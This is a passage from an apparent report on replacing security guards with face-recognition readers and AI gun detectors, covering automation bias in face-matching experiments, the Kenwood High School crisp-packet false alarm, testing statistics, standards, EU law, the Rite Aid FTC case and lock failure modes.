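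Even a tenth is a far higher share of impostors than a guard would see. At the 2,000-person site, with photographs of kiosk quality, about one refusal in 6,700 involved an impostor. A guard who let everyone through after 6,700 refusals would make one mistake, admitting the impostor. A guard who reviewed those refusals with the Sydney officers' error rates would wrongly turn away about 400 employees and have an 86% chance of catching the impostor.

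The careless guard would therefore make far fewer mistakes, and only the careful one would get complaints from employees kept outside. The low-prevalence effect may partly be a reasonable response to the odds, so telling guards to concentrate is unlikely to fix it. The site needs to make clear that one missed impostor matters more than many delayed employees, and to check how often its guards miss impostors.

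Guards also get worse at matching faces as a shift goes on. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite studies in which people became considerably less accurate on mismatched pairs over one long session. This is a loss of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens. *Face matching in a long task* (2015) tested enforced rest and switching desks as remedies, but neither maintained accuracy.

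Both problems would affect anyone watching the cameras that may replace the barracks night watch in South Korea. A soldier could watch footage of an empty corridor for months before anyone deserted.

### When the machine answers first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The opposite mistake is disuse, ignoring a machine that is usually right. Someone with calibrated trust avoids both by relying on the machine as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies.

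Fysh and Bindemann ran an early test of automation bias in face matching. They showed people pairs of faces with labels from an invented algorithm, which was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. People did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, looked for the cause. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people" and believed that a computer or another person had made the decision. The researchers had assigned the labels themselves, so that about half of the volunteers who saw labels saw a given pair labeled "same person" and the rest saw it labeled "different people".

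| Label on the pair | Same person, correctly accepted | Different people, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels distract people from the faces. If so, the volunteers with labels should have been worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Howard and colleagues measured this ability with a standard formula:

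d′ = z(share of same-person pairs accepted) − z(share of different-person pairs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. d′ was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", and the margins of error overlapped. The labels instead changed how similar two faces had to look before a volunteer accepted them as a match, much as a site can change the threshold of a face matcher.

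Trying harder is unlikely to protect a guard from the machine's mistakes, because the guard may already be looking carefully. Hiding the machine's decision until the guard has made their own should work better.

The volunteers' stated trust was a poor guide to their behaviour. Before the test, 18% said they distrusted other people to identify someone and only 8% said they distrusted a computer, yet labels from either source swayed them equally. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reported a later experiment in which an algorithm's decisions had more influence when the faces wore masks. People seem to rely on the algorithm most when faces are hard to compare, including in some cases that are also hard for the algorithm.

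### Does the pair beat the algorithm?

Experiments with random labels can show that a verdict sways people, but not whether a good algorithm helps them. Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock studied whether one does in five experiments, which Mueller and colleagues summarise. The algorithm was more than 90% accurate, and the participants knew its exact accuracy. Most did better with its help than without it, but the average person with the algorithm did far worse than the algorithm alone. People missed its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

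In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge whether 78 pairs of faces showed the same person. Half of the pairs did. Each pair stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. The participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated algorithm's answer, and then gave a final one. They knew that the algorithm was right 92.3% of the time. Its six errors were on pairs that were difficult for a real algorithm.

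The participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% with the algorithm's help. They would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had always accepted the algorithm's answer.

According to the published counts, participants switched to the machine's answer 1,651 times in about 10,000 trials, correcting a mistake 1,513 times and creating one 138 times. But their final answers included at least 1,350 errors on pairs that the machine had judged correctly. They therefore made far more errors by not using the machine's correct answers (disuse) than by switching to its wrong ones (automation bias).

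Calibrated trust would have meant siding with the machine in nearly every disagreement. If a person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, then

chance that the machine is right when they disagree = m(1 − h) / (m(1 − h) + h(1 − m))

With human accuracy at 65.3% and machine accuracy at 92.3%, the machine has an 86% chance of being right when the two disagree. Participants who said they were "definitely" sure of their first answer were right only 73.9% of the time. Even they should have deferred to the machine, which would still be right in 81% of such disagreements.

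As the matcher improves, a sensible reviewer should agree with it more often, until the review catches no errors. When Hua's algorithm was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level after they saw its verdict. The figures also imply that people were right on fewer than half of those pairs before seeing the verdict. Carragher and Hancock also found that people and software tended to struggle with the same faces, which makes a human second opinion much less useful where both are likely to make the same mistake.

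Mueller and colleagues made the test more realistic by using 160 pairs, of which only 10% were mismatches, and showing participants the verdicts of a real algorithm. Participants knew that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. It judged every pair correctly, and none of them matched its score. Because the algorithm made no errors for people to correct, the experiment could only show whether they made its decisions worse. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw a plain "match" or "mismatch" or a similarity score, but the plain verdict made them more inclined to answer "match" and overconfident on difficult pairs. A site that does show the verdict should probably show the score as well.

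These were online studies of volunteers, most of whom presumably had no professional experience, and Hua's participants could not look at the faces again before giving their final answer. A guard can look at the person in front of him, but so could the Sydney officers, who also had years of practice and still accepted one false photograph in seven. I expect experienced guards to do somewhat better than these volunteers, but not well enough to catch the errors of a leading matcher.

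### What a guard can add or undo

"A human in the loop" can mean opposite things. At some sites the guard may admit someone the reader rejects, while at others the guard must also approve everyone the reader accepts. The table applies the Sydney officers' error rates to the 2,000-person site with the best matching software, assuming that the guard's errors are independent of the reader's.

| Who decides | Employees wrongly refused a year | Chance that an impostor gets in |
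|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 2,800 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Guard may overrule a refusal | about 170 | about 1 in 7 |
| Guard must also approve each acceptance | about 123,000 | about 1 in 700,000 |

Most sites want the arrangement in the middle row because it spares honest employees. But it removes nearly all of the reader's protection against strangers, because an impostor now has to fool only the guard. The low-prevalence effect could further improve the impostor's chances. A guard who handles refusals therefore needs more evidence than a face and a photograph, and could ask for a second credential or phone the employee's manager.

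A guard is more useful for noticing things that the matcher doesn't check. Howard and colleagues mention suspicious behaviour, fakes such as photographs, and cases where automated matching is unsuitable. A guard can see, for example, that someone is holding a tablet up to the camera. The face-matching experiments did not measure how well guards do this, but in these cases the guard has information that the software lacks.

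### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Reviewing a gun alarm is a different task, because the detector raises many false alarms that a person can recognise. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, and had been eating a packet of crisps. Software from Omnilert, the company whose system had missed the gun at Antioch, flagged what he was holding as a possible firearm.

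The company's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it within seconds. In The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it. He said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who was shown the image by police, said it looked like a bag of chips.

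Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert reached the district at 7:04 pm. Between 7:05 and 7:06, two district safety officials and a member of the county police reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the crisp packet.

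Two teams of reviewers had reached different decisions about the same alarm. The district's team took longer and had a short video, which may have helped. The teams also applied different standards. Omnilert says it forwards anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Its staff had "verified" only that the image needed further review, but a principal who receives a verified gun alert could easily think they had confirmed a gun.

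### How a cancelled alarm reached the police

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints. According to The Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal said she tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

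Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Only the district's safety office could validate or cancel it, and the district says other school staff were notified "for awareness purposes". The principal therefore received an alarming picture but had no decision to make. The district's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should work directly with the central safety office. If she was unsure of the rule, the principal doesn't deserve all the blame for breaking it. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it gave investigators no attendance records to confirm this.

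The inspector general also found that the district loses control of the notifications once police become involved, WMAR-2 News reported. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025.

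Allen's family suspected racial bias because he is Black. The inspector general found none, and noted that the software analyzes objects and movement, not race. That answers the charge that it deliberately targets Black students, but software that doesn't use race as an input can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Only a comparison of false alarms by group would show whether this detector does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which that comparison wouldn't show.

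The detector and the review worked as intended, since the software raised a doubtful case and trained people dismissed it. The failure was in the rest of the alarm system, which includes the messages, the phones and the call to the police. Rogers, speaking for the district, said that the system "did what it was supposed to do". GovTech reported that Omnilert, the vendor, called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed.

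### The lawsuit and the figure of 99 per cent

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, school officials and police officers on 17 November 2026. The students want damages and an order that would stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on their allegations. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports the complaint's claim that officers handcuffed and searched all four boys, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says police detained all four and searched only one.

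The complaint also alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. If so, the screenshot reached the officer without the cancellation attached. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer says the principal had overridden the cancellation. The inspector general found instead that she hadn't noticed it, and a court may have to decide between the two explanations. Omnilert apologised to the students in a statement to the broadcaster and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

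The students allege that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) compares this claim with the inspector general's figures. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required it to notify police. For every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four went on to the police. Some of the others involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not all software mistakes. Human reviewers therefore remove many needless alarms, but the figures don't show how many real guns they dismissed, if any.

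According to the complaint, the software gave the crisp packet a 90% probability of being a firearm. Someone who took that number literally would expect nine in ten such alerts to be real, but fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts needed the police. Neither a detector's confidence score nor a face matcher's similarity score is a probability. Reviewers could better judge how much to trust an alert if the screen showed how many past alerts with similar scores had involved real guns.

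### The clarinet

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, a false alarm got past the human reviewers. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the district pays $250,000 for ZeroEyes, whose analysts are meant to check each detection. The school locked down and police responded because a student's clarinet had been mistaken for a gun.

The principal's message to parents warned about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests the way the student held the clarinet contributed to the mistake. At Kenwood, too, investigators attributed the alert partly to the position and angle of Allen's hand. An analyst who reviews the same still image the software processed may well make the same mistake, just as the same faces are difficult for both people and face matchers. A few seconds of video, or a call to someone in the corridor,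 would give the analyst evidence the detector didn't have.

Such checks take time, which is scarce if the gun is real. A school could lock its doors on the first report but keep armed officers from confronting anyone until a second person has checked the video.

### What makes a review work

Having the guard judge independently of the machine has the best experimental support. Both Howard and Hua cite studies in which combining separate decisions by people and algorithms worked better than using either alone. Hua's participants judged first and then saw the algorithm's verdict, but they still did much worse than the algorithm, so judging first isn't enough. The guard should record a decision and a level of confidence, and a fixed rule should combine these with the machine's score. That would be practical for doubtful enrolments, but probably too slow for a queue at a door.

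More time helps reviewers a little. Hua's participants scored 77.6% with the algorithm's help after seeing the faces for two seconds and 79.8% after ten. Extra time probably helps more when the reviewer can use it to get new information, as with the video at Kenwood.

These experiments only indirectly support the use of inserted test cases. A site could have staff pose as impostors, or mix recorded images of guns with the live alarms, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Reviewers would then see apparent threats more often and get the feedback that the Sydney officers lacked. Even with the best matching software, the 2,000-person site would need about 300 tests a year, or just over one per working day, for impostors to make up a tenth of the refusals. People missed nearly half of the mismatches when mismatches were that common, so the tests might not improve the guards' performance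 much. The site could at least use them to measure how often its guards miss impostors, which would be hard to do with only ten real ones a year. Gun tests need a safeguard so that a test image can never reach the police as a real alarm.

The argument for giving one person or office the authority to cancel an alarm is based on what happened at Kenwood, not on experiments. The safety office formally had that authority, but the police acted on a report from someone without it. A dispatcher could call the safety office before sending officers to a camera alarm, unless the caller has seen a gun in person. The call would take seconds. At 7:17 that evening, the office had known for 11 minutes that there was no gun.

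A cancellation also has to reach everyone who received the alarm, including people who got it second-hand. Omnilert says it notified every original recipient, but sending another message was not enough. The system could replace the picture with a cancellation notice, which anyone who opened the link would see first. It can't recall a screenshot, so the safety office also needed to radio the officers on their way to the school.

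## What testing can establish before people rely on the system

A site can measure within a week how often a face reader rejects employees. Measuring how often it would admit a stranger can take millions of comparisons, and no number of trials can rule out an attack that the testers never tried. A certificate or a successful pilot usually covers only some of these failures, so a buyer needs to know what kind of test was done.

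### Stored images, volunteers and the real door

Howard and colleagues divide biometric tests into technology, scenario and operational tests. In a technology test, software processes a fixed set of stored images, as in NIST's tests of face matching and presentation attack detection (PAD). In a scenario test, volunteers use the whole device in a setting that imitates its intended use. In an operational test, the device runs at the site with the people who normally pass through it.

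| Test | What it measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Software on stored images | Error rates over millions of comparisons, with the same images for every product | The camera, the light at the door, users' behaviour, waiting times |
| Whole device with volunteers | Refusals, speed and staged attacks under known conditions | Weather, crowds, people who are late or unwilling |
| Device at the site | Refusals, queues and breakdowns in daily use | Most false matches, and often the causes of failures |

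A test at the site is a poor way to measure false matches, because testers can count them only when they know who each person really is. If the reader matches an impostor to an employee, the log records an ordinary entry and nobody learns of the error.

Slides from the US Department of Homeland Security rank test methods by how favorable their results tend to be. Laboratory tests with experienced users show best-case performance. Tests with untrained volunteers are more realistic but still optimistic, and their results depend on whether staff guide people or leave them to read the signs. Field tests reveal errors that occur in actual use, but make it hard to separate the causes of those errors or try an alternative.

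Arun Vemury, who ran biometric research at the Department of Homeland Security, told HSToday that when a pilot test at an airport went badly, nobody could tell whether to blame the equipment, a delay or the weather. So in 2014 the department set up a test facility in Maryland where it could change one condition at a time. Over nearly two years it evaluated more than 150 devices and algorithms, with more than 2,000 volunteers from 53 countries. Biometric Update's *DHS ‘very pleased’ with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D* describes a later round that put 364 people through a mock security checkpoint with a realistic time limit.

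A field test can still overturn a choice that looks right in the laboratory. In 2016 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tried face and iris cameras on pedestrians at Otay Mesa, on the Californian border. According to CBP's *Southern Border Pedestrian Field Test Summary Report*, iris recognition was the most accurate once the camera had an image, but no technology matched travellers satisfactorily, mainly because the cameras often failed to get one. CBP therefore used an operational match rate, which counts everyone who should have matched:

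operational match rate = share of people captured × share of captured people matched

If a camera captures 80% of people and the software matches 99% of those, the system matches only 79% of people overall, though a vendor could truthfully advertise the 99%. Biometric Update's *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system* repeats an official "technical match rate" of over 99% for CBP's current face system at land crossings, without defining the term. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask whether it includes people the camera missed.

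The Otay Mesa test also measured speed. Kiosks were more accurate than cameras that photographed people as they walked, but they handled 1.9 travellers a minute per lane, compared with 4.6 for the walking lanes. CBP ran the test for twelve weeks and treated the last six as a separate stage, because by then many travellers had used the equipment before. An employer should do the same, since how staff use a reader in the first week is a poor guide to how they will use it in the tenth.

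### From a replica to the bridge at Progreso

CBP's latest facial recognition trial combined controlled tests with tests at a real border crossing. More than 1.1 million pedestrians a year leave the United States over the Progreso International Bridge in Texas, and CBP wants to recognise them without stopping them. Biometric Update's *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit* reports that the Department of Homeland Security invited six companies to its Maryland facility in early 2026 and chose three systems. The department then built a replica of the bridge's exit corridor, where the companies could adjust their equipment, and moved the systems to the real bridge in May.

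On the bridge, the cameras had to work despite umbrellas, sunglasses, changing daylight and people walking at different speeds. Testing in the replica first makes sense because if a system works there but fails on the bridge, engineers can narrow the cause to the few things the replica lacked.

The public cannot make that comparison because DHS published no capture rates, match rates or false match rates, and no results by demographic group. *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (Edwards, 2026) quotes CBP's Larry Panetta as saying that image capture "exceeded expectations" by day and night, but good capture is only the first factor in the operational match rate. The trial shows that CBP followed a sound procedure, but it doesn't establish how well the systems performed.

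The National Safe Skies Alliance's restricted report on the face reader at Honolulu airport raises a similar problem. According to Biometric Update, the alliance's evaluations cover reliability and maintainability as well as detection, and any buyer of a door reader would want those results. Some secrecy is justified because a description of how a reader failed could help an intruder. But the alliance could publish how often the reader refused authorized employees, since that would help an intruder very little.

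A buyer should also check which product was tested. Alcatraz announced in January 2026 that its "Rock X" had completed the evaluation, but National Safe Skies Alliance's *Report List* (2026) gives the product as "The Rock" and the year as 2024. These may be the same device. If Alcatraz has changed the camera or software since the test, the test report describes a reader the company no longer sells.

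The same list shows more thorough testing of fence sensors. The alliance evaluated one FiberRanger model at Pittsburgh airport in 2024, at its own test ground in Tennessee in 2025 and at Boise airport in 2026. A sensor that performs well in all three places is a much safer purchase than one with a single good result, because wind, soil and fencing differ between sites.

### How many trials without an error

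Suppose testers hold a mask up to a reader 20 times and the reader rejects it every time. The reader might still accept a mask about one time in ten, and the testers might have been lucky. They can calculate how many trials they need to make such luck unlikely.

If the true error rate is e, the chance that one trial passes without an error is 1 − e. The chance that n independent trials all do so is (1 − e)^n. The testers want this chance to be at most 5%, so that a reader as bad as e would rarely pass. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

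n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

If a system makes no errors in 29 trials, testers can exclude an error rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. The number of trials they need is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate they want to exclude. For an error rate of 10%, this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29. For small error rates, the result is close to 3/e, which statisticians call the rule of three.

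| Error rate to exclude | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The last column shows the effect of a single error. Testers have to decide in advance how many errors they will allow, because if they keep adding trials until the results look good, a bad reader will eventually pass.

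A strict test can also fail a good product. A reader that accepts one mask in 200 has half the error rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. A site that wants to reliably pass such a reader needs a larger test that allows some errors.

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent. Testers who present one mask 299 times learn a lot about how the system handles that mask, but little about how it handles others. If they divide the 299 trials among ten masks, the effective number of trials may be closer to 10 than to 299, and ten successes exclude only error rates above about 26%.

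Face matching has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Excluding a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million independent pairs of faces, which would require 6 million people if no one appeared twice. Testers can make that many pairs from 2,450 volunteers by pairing each with every other, but the pairs are not independent. Each person appears in 2,449 of them, so one volunteer whose face the software handles badly can produce many errors. An employer cannot test 6 million people at its own door and has to rely on large technology tests for the rarest errors.

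### Attacks that nobody tried

A face reader that rejects printed photographs in all 299 trials could still accept every silicone mask, because none of those trials used a mask.

Testers learn little about how well a reader rejects masks by adding a few masks to a large set of photographs. If the reader rejects all 299 fakes in a test with 270 photographs and 29 masks, the testers can rule out error rates above about 1% for photographs but only above 10% for masks.

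Ordinary users do not study the reader before they use it, so a sample of last month's employees is a fair guide to next month's, but an attacker chooses his method after seeing the defence. If he learns that the reader measures depth, he will not bring a photograph. He may also buy the same model and practise at home, so that the first attack the site records follows many failed attempts elsewhere. The attacks on an installed reader will therefore differ from those in the test, partly because attackers will avoid methods that the reader was tested against.

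Tests with fakes are useful for estimating how much effort an attack takes. The site can give skilled testers a budget and a deadline, let them use any method within agreed limits, and ask for the cheapest attack that worked. Such a test doesn't produce an error rate, but if two specialists spend ten days and $5,000 without getting in, the site can conclude that a casual thief is unlikely to succeed. Someone with more money or a better idea may still get in.

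Testers should be allowed to look for ways in that don't involve fooling the camera. Earlier sections described intruders who tailgate, re-enrol under an employee's name or edit the reader's database, and a team that may only hold things up to the camera would miss all of these.

### Standards for doors and standards for logins

Most documents relevant to certifying a reader describe how to run a test or protect a login, and few cover doors. Vendors still often present a certificate as proof that a reader is secure.

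| Document | Edition | Main requirement | Written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | 2021 | Sound design and reporting of tests of matching errors; no pass mark | Any biometric system |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | 2023 | Separate results for each type of fake, and for honest users; no pass mark | Any biometric system |
| FIDO biometric certification | Updated periodically | At most 1 false accept in 10,000, plus laboratory tests with fakes | Phones and other login devices |
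| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | 2025 | FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better, combined with a physical device | Online login |
| FIPS 201-3 | 2022 | A government identity card with cryptographic keys and biometric records | Doors and computers at US federal sites |
| UK guidance from the NPSA | Updated periodically | Evaluation of security products, including their resistance to hacking | Protected buildings and sites |

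ISO/IEC 19795 is the international standard for biometric testing. Its first part includes the rule of three and the rule of 30. Under the rule of 30, testers who have seen 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the rate they measured. A separate part, from 2011, describes a standard test for access control. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard for testing how well systems detect fakes, and it defines the APCER and BPCER measures that PAD testers report.

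Neither standard sets a limit that a product must meet, so a laboratory can follow ISO/IEC 30107-3 correctly and find that a reader accepts half of all masks. When a vendor advertises "ISO 30107-3 Level 2", the laboratory, not the standard, defines the level. The best-known scheme, from the American laboratory iBeta, uses fakes costing up to about $30 at Level 1 and about $300 at Level 2. Vendors' announcements typically describe 150 attempts with each type of fake. If none succeeded and the attempts were independent, the test would rule out an error rate above about 2% for those types, but not for a more expensive fake such as a $3,000 mask.

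The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logins without passwords, does set limits. Its rules require at least 245 people in a face test, enough to form 29,890 pairs. That is almost exactly the 30,000 that the rule of three gives for an error rate of 1 in 10,000, though the pairs, as in other such tests, are not independent.

NIST's SP 800-63-4 guidelines set the same limit for online services and explicitly exclude physical access to buildings. The limit is strict enough when a person must also present an enrolled phone or card. But at a door that works by face alone and has 2,000 people enrolled, a system that only just met the limit would let in about 18% of strangers who tried. A product could therefore meet the standard for online services and still be unsuitable for such a door.

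FIPS 201-3 governs the identity cards that US federal employees and contractors use, including to enter buildings. Its companion guidance covers which checks suit which areas of a building. The standard ranks a biometric check watched by an attendant above the same check without one. It doesn't cover private companies or visitors, but a company could borrow the idea of a card that holds a signed biometric record.

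Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises sites that face terrorism or espionage, evaluates products and lists approved ones in a catalogue. Its scheme for the cyber security of physical security systems covers equipment such as door controllers. An evaluation under this scheme could catch flaws like those Kaspersky found in ZKTeco's terminal.

### What European law requires

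The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use of AI. It defines this as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance. The listing excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, and the Act's preamble gives "security access to premises" as an example of such verification.

A system that has an employee tap a card and look at a reader is therefore outside this high-risk category. A camera that compares everyone crossing a lobby with a list of banned visitors is probably inside it. A door that works by face alone is harder to classify because it has to search stored faces for a match. But the employee takes an active part by stepping up to the door, which probably keeps it out of the "remote" category. That reasoning would no longer apply if the company also used the reader's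 camera to recognise people walking past.

For remote identification, the Act forbids the user of a system to act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. At the error rates of the Sydney passport officers, one reviewer would wrongly confirm 14% of false matches. If two reviewers' errors were independent, both would wrongly confirm only about 2% of false matches, but at least one of them would reject about 12% of correct matches. In practice, adding a second reviewer would prevent fewer false confirmations than this, because people find the same faces difficult and both reviewers would know that the software had declared a match.

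National or EU law can waive the second reviewer for police, migration, border and asylum work where legislators consider the requirement disproportionate. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect a driver at the gate of an army base. A separate rule bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

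The two-person rule does not apply yet because an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Data protection law already applies to all these systems, including a simple door that checks a card and a face, because it treats biometric data used to identify people as especially sensitive.

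### Rite Aid's eight years without a test

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Some states regulate biometric data, and Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, and it used that power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. FTC (2023) alleges in its court complaint that the company did not test the software's accuracy before buying it, during the pilot or afterwards. In its contract with Rite Aid, the first vendor disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

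Rite Aid could have predicted frequent false alerts with a rough calculation. It enrolled at least tens of thousands of people. With a hypothetical false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and 20,000 enrolled faces, about 2% of innocent customers would set off an alert, or ten a day in a shop with 500 customers a day. Rite Aid's real rate was probably higher, since many of its pictures came from security cameras and phones, and staff were told to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

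The company's own records also contained the evidence. One enrolled face produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles, too many for one shoplifter to have visited in that time. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same face in a distant city that one person could hardly have caused both. Anyone who sorted the alerts by name and place could have seen the problem without laboratory tests.

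Employees had little chance of correcting a false match. The alerts generally omitted the confidence score, and most included an instruction to approach the customer and ask him or her to leave. In one case the software matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and they called the police before noticing the error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

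The harm fell unevenly across racial groups. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Even if the software had been equally accurate for all groups, this placement would have exposed more non-white customers to false alerts. The FTC says false matches were also more likely in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

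Rite Aid settled these allegations, and no court ruled on them. The FTC announced that the settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. If the company later uses any automated biometric security system, it must tell customers when it enrols them or acts against them because of a match, and reply in writing to their complaints. Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition* notes that the company may not deploy a system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" of its accuracy.

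The order binds only Rite Aid, but other companies can read it as a guide to what the FTC considers unreasonable. In the modified order, the FTC defines an automated system as one that produces a result about a person "notwithstanding any assistance by a human being", so having an employee review the software's results would not have exempted Rite Aid from the rules.

### When the power or the network fails

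Even an accurate face reader needs electricity, and so does the lock it controls. Engineers call a lock "fail-safe" if it opens when the power fails and "fail-secure" if it stays shut. A magnetic lock is fail-safe because only the current holds the door shut. Someone who can cut the power to such a lock can walk in without a face check.

A door can keep intruders out and still let people escape if it locks from the outside but always opens from the inside with a mechanical handle. Fire rules generally require that people can leave without a card, a face check or special knowledge. Two-door portals need particular care, because a power cut could trap someone between the doors.

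Where a fire alarm releases the locks, an intruder can set off the alarm and enter as everyone else leaves. The site cannot keep the doors locked during an alarm, so it needs guards or cameras at those doors and a check of the building before staff return.

A network failure is easy to overlook. If the reader loses contact with the central system, it can refuse everyone, accept a card alone or use its last saved list of employees. Refusing everyone sends the whole workforce to the guard. Accepting a card alone lets someone with a stolen card get in by unplugging the reader's network cable. The saved list is usually the best choice, but it may still include someone dismissed that morning, so the site should limit how long a reader can work without an update.

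The site can test most of this without statistics. It can switch off the power, disconnect the network and sound the fire alarm, one at a time and then together, while staff at each door record what happens. It should also keep the power off until the backup battery runs out, because a door that works properly at first may not do so hours later.

### Before the guard leaves

A guard at a door does several jobs, and software may be ready to take over only some of them. Experiments on human review suggest that when a leading face matcher has good images, a site loses little if guards stop comparing faces. But a guard may also notice a tablet held in front of the camera, stop a tailgater and help an employee whom the system has refused. The site needs separate evidence for each of these jobs before it removes the guard.

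The 2,000-person site could collect much of that evidence while the guard is still there. With 8,000 entries a day, even the best matching software, at a false rejection rate of 0.14%, would produce 30 errors in under three days, enough for a fair estimate of the rate. Estimates for small groups take longer. If 40 employees belong to a group that the software may handle badly, they make only 160 entries a day, so 30 errors at the same rate would take more than six months. The site can shorten this by asking some of them to make extra attempts.

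To look for false matches, the site can compare every employee's template with every other. With 2,000 employees, that gives 1,999,000 pairs, and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about 20 false matches. Who is in those pairs matters as much as how many there are. If most of them are women from one small department, those women are the most likely to be accepted as one another, and their risk is higher than the average rate suggests. The site should have a lawful basis for the test and delete the results once it has acted on them.

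Staged attacks should cover the whole entrance, including the fallback procedure and the badge office. One tester could use a borrowed card and, after being refused, ask the guard to let him in. Another could ask a clerk to replace an employee's photograph. The same method works for other human checks. A South Korean commander planning to replace a barracks night watch with cameras could first have soldiers leave their beds on 59 unannounced occasions. If someone noticed every absence in time, he could rule out a miss rate of 5% or more, at least for absences like those.

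The site must then be able to reconstruct what the system did. A useful log records the time, score, threshold, software version and decision, along with the name of anyone who overruled the decision. The Rite Aid case shows why somebody must also read the log. Logs of employees' movements are sensitive, so the site should restrict access and set a date for deleting them.

An update can make earlier test results unreliable, since a new version of the software may produce different scores. The site can keep a fixed set of comparisons, with the employees' consent, and run it through the old and new versions before installing the update. It should also repeat the tests with fakes, because a change that helps the reader work in bad light may also make it more likely to accept photographs. The contract should forbid the supplier from updating readers remotely without notice, because the site would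 then have no say in whether to install the update.

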